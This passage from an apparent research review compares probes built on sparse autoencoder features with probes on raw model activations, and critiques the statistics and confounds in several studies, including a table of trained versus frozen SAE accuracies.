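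Goodfire reports that its SAE probe reached an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% for prompting the same model to do the task, and cost 10 to 500 times less than larger models with comparable accuracy. Neither comparison tests SAE features against raw activations. The first shows that probing worked better than prompting, and a raw probe on the same small model would save as much money. Goodfire gives the recall of SAE and raw probes on real messages only in charts.

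Some of the company's findings are unfavorable to its product. A much smaller language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probe when a prediction had to cover exactly the right words, and outperformed it when covering half of them was enough. On English messages alone, SAE probes did not outperform raw probes, at least on synthetic data. The comparison between languages used different SAEs, and a different version of the model for Japanese, so it cannot show that language caused the difference in results.

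Goodfire's result supports the fixed-layer claim for one task at layer 12. It is also some evidence for the added-method claim, because a company that could choose among several methods chose an SAE probe. The result comes from one task and one client, so it is a single data point for any wider claim.

### Pooling, classifiers and the choice of features

Gallifant and colleagues also report gains for SAE features. On toxic text in several languages, their SAE probes had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 and the raw probes 0.80 to 0.85, whether trained on a tenth of the data or all of it. The SAE probe used all the features, summed over every token, while the raw probe used only the last token, so the gap could come from the extra tokens. It could also come from the features themselves or from the SAE probe's on-off coding, a non-linear step that the raw probe lacks.

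The advantage of SAE features also depends on looking at the best results. Across layers, models and pairs of training and test languages, SAE features had the highest scores but also the widest spread, while raw activations were more consistent. A small selection of SAE features had a higher average score than the full set. These results are more relevant to the claim that SAE features do better when each method uses its own best layer than to the claim that they do better on average across layers. The layers differed little, with middle layers typically only slightly ahead.

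Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes rarely outperform probes on raw activations, and Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge that their findings differ. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), who survey 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, explain that both results can be correct. Only Kantamneni and colleagues gave the raw probe attention pooling, so the two studies addressed different questions.

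The survey does not attribute the whole disagreement to pooling. Both studies examined pooling, and they also differ in their data, feature selection and classifiers. Attributing the disagreement to one of these factors would require varying it while holding the others fixed.

The choice of classifier affected the results of Goodfire's experiment, where an attention probe on SAE features did worse than a random forest on the same features. Goodfire tried logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees, then kept the best for each input, which was a random forest for SAE features and XGBoost for raw activations. Decision trees usually split the data on one number at a time, which suits SAE features better than raw activations, whose single dimensions usually mean little. This disadvantage is unlikely to explain the whole result, since logistic regression did no better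 than XGBoost on raw activations.

Differences in layer can go unnoticed in such comparisons. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark for steering the language a model replies in, where a direction from the raw activations at layer 20 scored 84.5 and one built from SAE features at layer 25 scored 42.3. The two methods did not have the same layers available, so the 42-point gap reflects differences between two complete pipelines and cannot be attributed to the SAE alone.

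As a remedy, the survey proposes crossing the factors by combining different SAEs with the same feature-selection rules, on fixed training, validation and test data, with raw probes that get the same labels and amount of tuning. For the disagreement over classification, a team could combine two inputs (raw activations and SAE features), three kinds of pooling (last token, sum and attention) and two classifiers (logistic regression and a random forest), giving 12 probes per dataset and layer. Averaging the difference between the inputs over the six combinations of pooling and classifier would then give a single paired difference for each dataset.

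### Few labels and many labels

Scarce labels are the other setting in which SAE features should help. Tyagi and Heimersheim study an extreme case, imagining a developer who has thousands of examples of a model's normal behaviour but only a few of misbehaviour. They trained spam probes on 1,750 negative examples and as few as one positive, and used 340 negative examples for honesty.

Their main finding is that, with one to ten positive examples, keeping all the negatives raised the AUC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty, compared with training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. With 50 to 150 positives, the benefit nearly disappeared. The gain was also unreliable when probes trained on emails were tested on spam text messages.

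The paper compares SAE and raw probes only through curves for individual probe types. It tests 13 types, most with four kinds of pooling, so a reader who picks the highest SAE curve and the highest raw curve is again choosing the best of several noisy scores. Ten random shuffles of the data show how much the results depend on the training examples, which is useful when there are so few, but the comparison covers only two tasks, with one layer for each. The researchers had no SAEs for the Qwen models, so they used transcoders, related networks that imitate a layer's MLP instead of reconstructing its input.

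The researchers describe one difference between the methods in the text. When they added synthetic spam written by a language model, SAE probes kept improving even with 10 or 20 times as many synthetic examples as real ones. Linear probes levelled off, and probes based on similarity to the class averages became much worse. SAE probes may be less affected by the style of synthetic text, which would fit Goodfire's result. The observation comes from one dataset at layer 20, and the researchers report no test of it. They plan to sweep over layers.

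*SynthSAEBench* supplies two million labelled examples and reports a mean F1 of 0.97 for raw probes and about 0.88 for the best SAE. These scores measure different things, so they don't directly compare raw activations with SAE features as inputs. Each raw probe learned 768 weights from labelled data, and the researchers tried 499 thresholds to find the one with the highest F1. The SAE was trained without labels, and the researchers matched each of its features to the closest true feature and counted any value above zero as a detection.

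The choice of threshold alone can change F1 a lot for rare features. The raw probes ranked examples almost perfectly, yet their mean F1 was below 1 even with tuned thresholds. An SAE feature could also rank examples very well and still have a low F1 because it responds weakly to many examples that lack the concept. The two averages also cover different sets of true features, the 4,096 most frequent ones for the raw probes and whichever ones its features matched for the SAE.

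The artificial data also suit a linear probe, because each true feature is constructed as a fixed direction in the activations. The results show that single SAE features can be imperfect detectors even under conditions that SAEs were designed for, and this is convincing because the results varied little across five training seeds. However, they do not directly test any of the five claims. A direct test would need a probe trained on the SAE's features with the same labels and thresholds as the raw probes.

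### What a win would show

Researchers disagree about whether these experiments test SAEs at all. In a comment on the DeepMind post, Marks argued that even a perfect SAE, with understandable features and nothing missing, might not give probes that transfer better than probes trained on raw activations. On this view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. A fairer test would have a person inspect the features and choose which the classifier may use.

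One of the post's authors replied that SAEs have to be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. The author would have accepted a narrow loss but thought a large gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. Both points can hold, because an engineer choosing a detector for harmful requests has good reason to prefer the raw probe, while someone who wants to know how well an SAE has captured a model's concepts learns less from the same result.

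A win for SAE features would also be ambiguous, as the partly frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues show. In one version, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values. In another, the encoder directions stay random, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. In a third, each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The first two versions each use two ways of drawing the random values, so there are five partly frozen SAEs for each fully trained one.

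The headline scores, 0.69 for the frozen SAE and 0.72 for the trained one, are accuracies for a probe on one feature, where guessing gives 0.50. The frozen SAE therefore kept about 86% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. The researchers drew its random directions to match the overall pattern of variation in real activations. When they drew the directions uniformly instead, the score was 0.67.

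To test whether such gaps exceed the noise, they trained each SAE with three random seeds and compared the trained SAE with each frozen version in a one-sided t-test. Two SAE designs at three locations gave 30 tests, and the trained SAE was significantly better in 21. The table breaks down these results and gives the average accuracy of the trained SAE and of the best frozen one.

| Model and layer | SAE design | Trained | Best frozen | Significant tests |
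|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | 0.721 | 0.692 | 4 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU | 0.704 | 0.702 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 19 | BatchTopK | 0.806 | 0.758 | 4 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 19 | JumpReLU | 0.813 | 0.736 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | BatchTopK | 0.766 | 0.752 | 2 of 5 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | JumpReLU | 0.798 | 0.768 | 4 of 5 |

Of the 30 tests, 21 are significant at the 5% level, compared with an average of 1.5 expected if training made no difference. But the five tests in each row all use the same three runs of the trained SAE, so if those runs happened to be good, all five tests would benefit. The rows are therefore a better unit than the tests. The trained SAE is ahead of the best frozen one in all six rows, which would happen by chance once in 64 times if the two were equally good. The two designs at each location also share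 probing tasks and training text, and counting only the three locations raises that chance to one in eight.

The evidence still favours a real benefit from training. The trained SAE beats the best frozen SAE by 0.033 on average, which understates its lead because the best of five frozen versions was picked by score. The trained SAE also had the higher average in all 30 comparisons, including the nine that were not significant. The lead seems to depend on the layer. Within Gemma 2 2B, it averages about 0.016 at layer 12 and 0.063 at layer 19.

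The count of 21 wins does not show which of the 30 differences are real. Korznikov and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests, and a recalculation from their published averages and standard deviations suggests that only about one result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 30 tests. One of the wins was over a frozen SAE whose training had failed completely, so its probe scored exactly 0.500.

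The nine non-significant results also do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that frozen SAEs match trained ones. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03, a test with three runs of each SAE detects a true gap of 0.03 only about a quarter of the time. With the same standard deviation, even the closest pair in the table, 0.704 and 0.702, has a 90% interval for the difference of about −0.05 to +0.05. Showing that accuracies are equivalent within 0.01 would take far more than three seeds.

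None of these tests includes a raw probe, but they affect how to interpret an SAE probe's win over one. Suppose that at layer 19 a probe on a trained SAE outperforms the raw probe by 0.010, and a probe on a frozen SAE outperforms the raw probe by 0.008. Most of the gain would then come from having tens of thousands of non-linear features to choose from, and little from what the trained SAE had learned about the model's concepts. An engineer could still use the better probe, but a researcher who wants to credit the learned features would need the trained SAE to beat the frozen one as well, at the same layer and with the same number of selected features.
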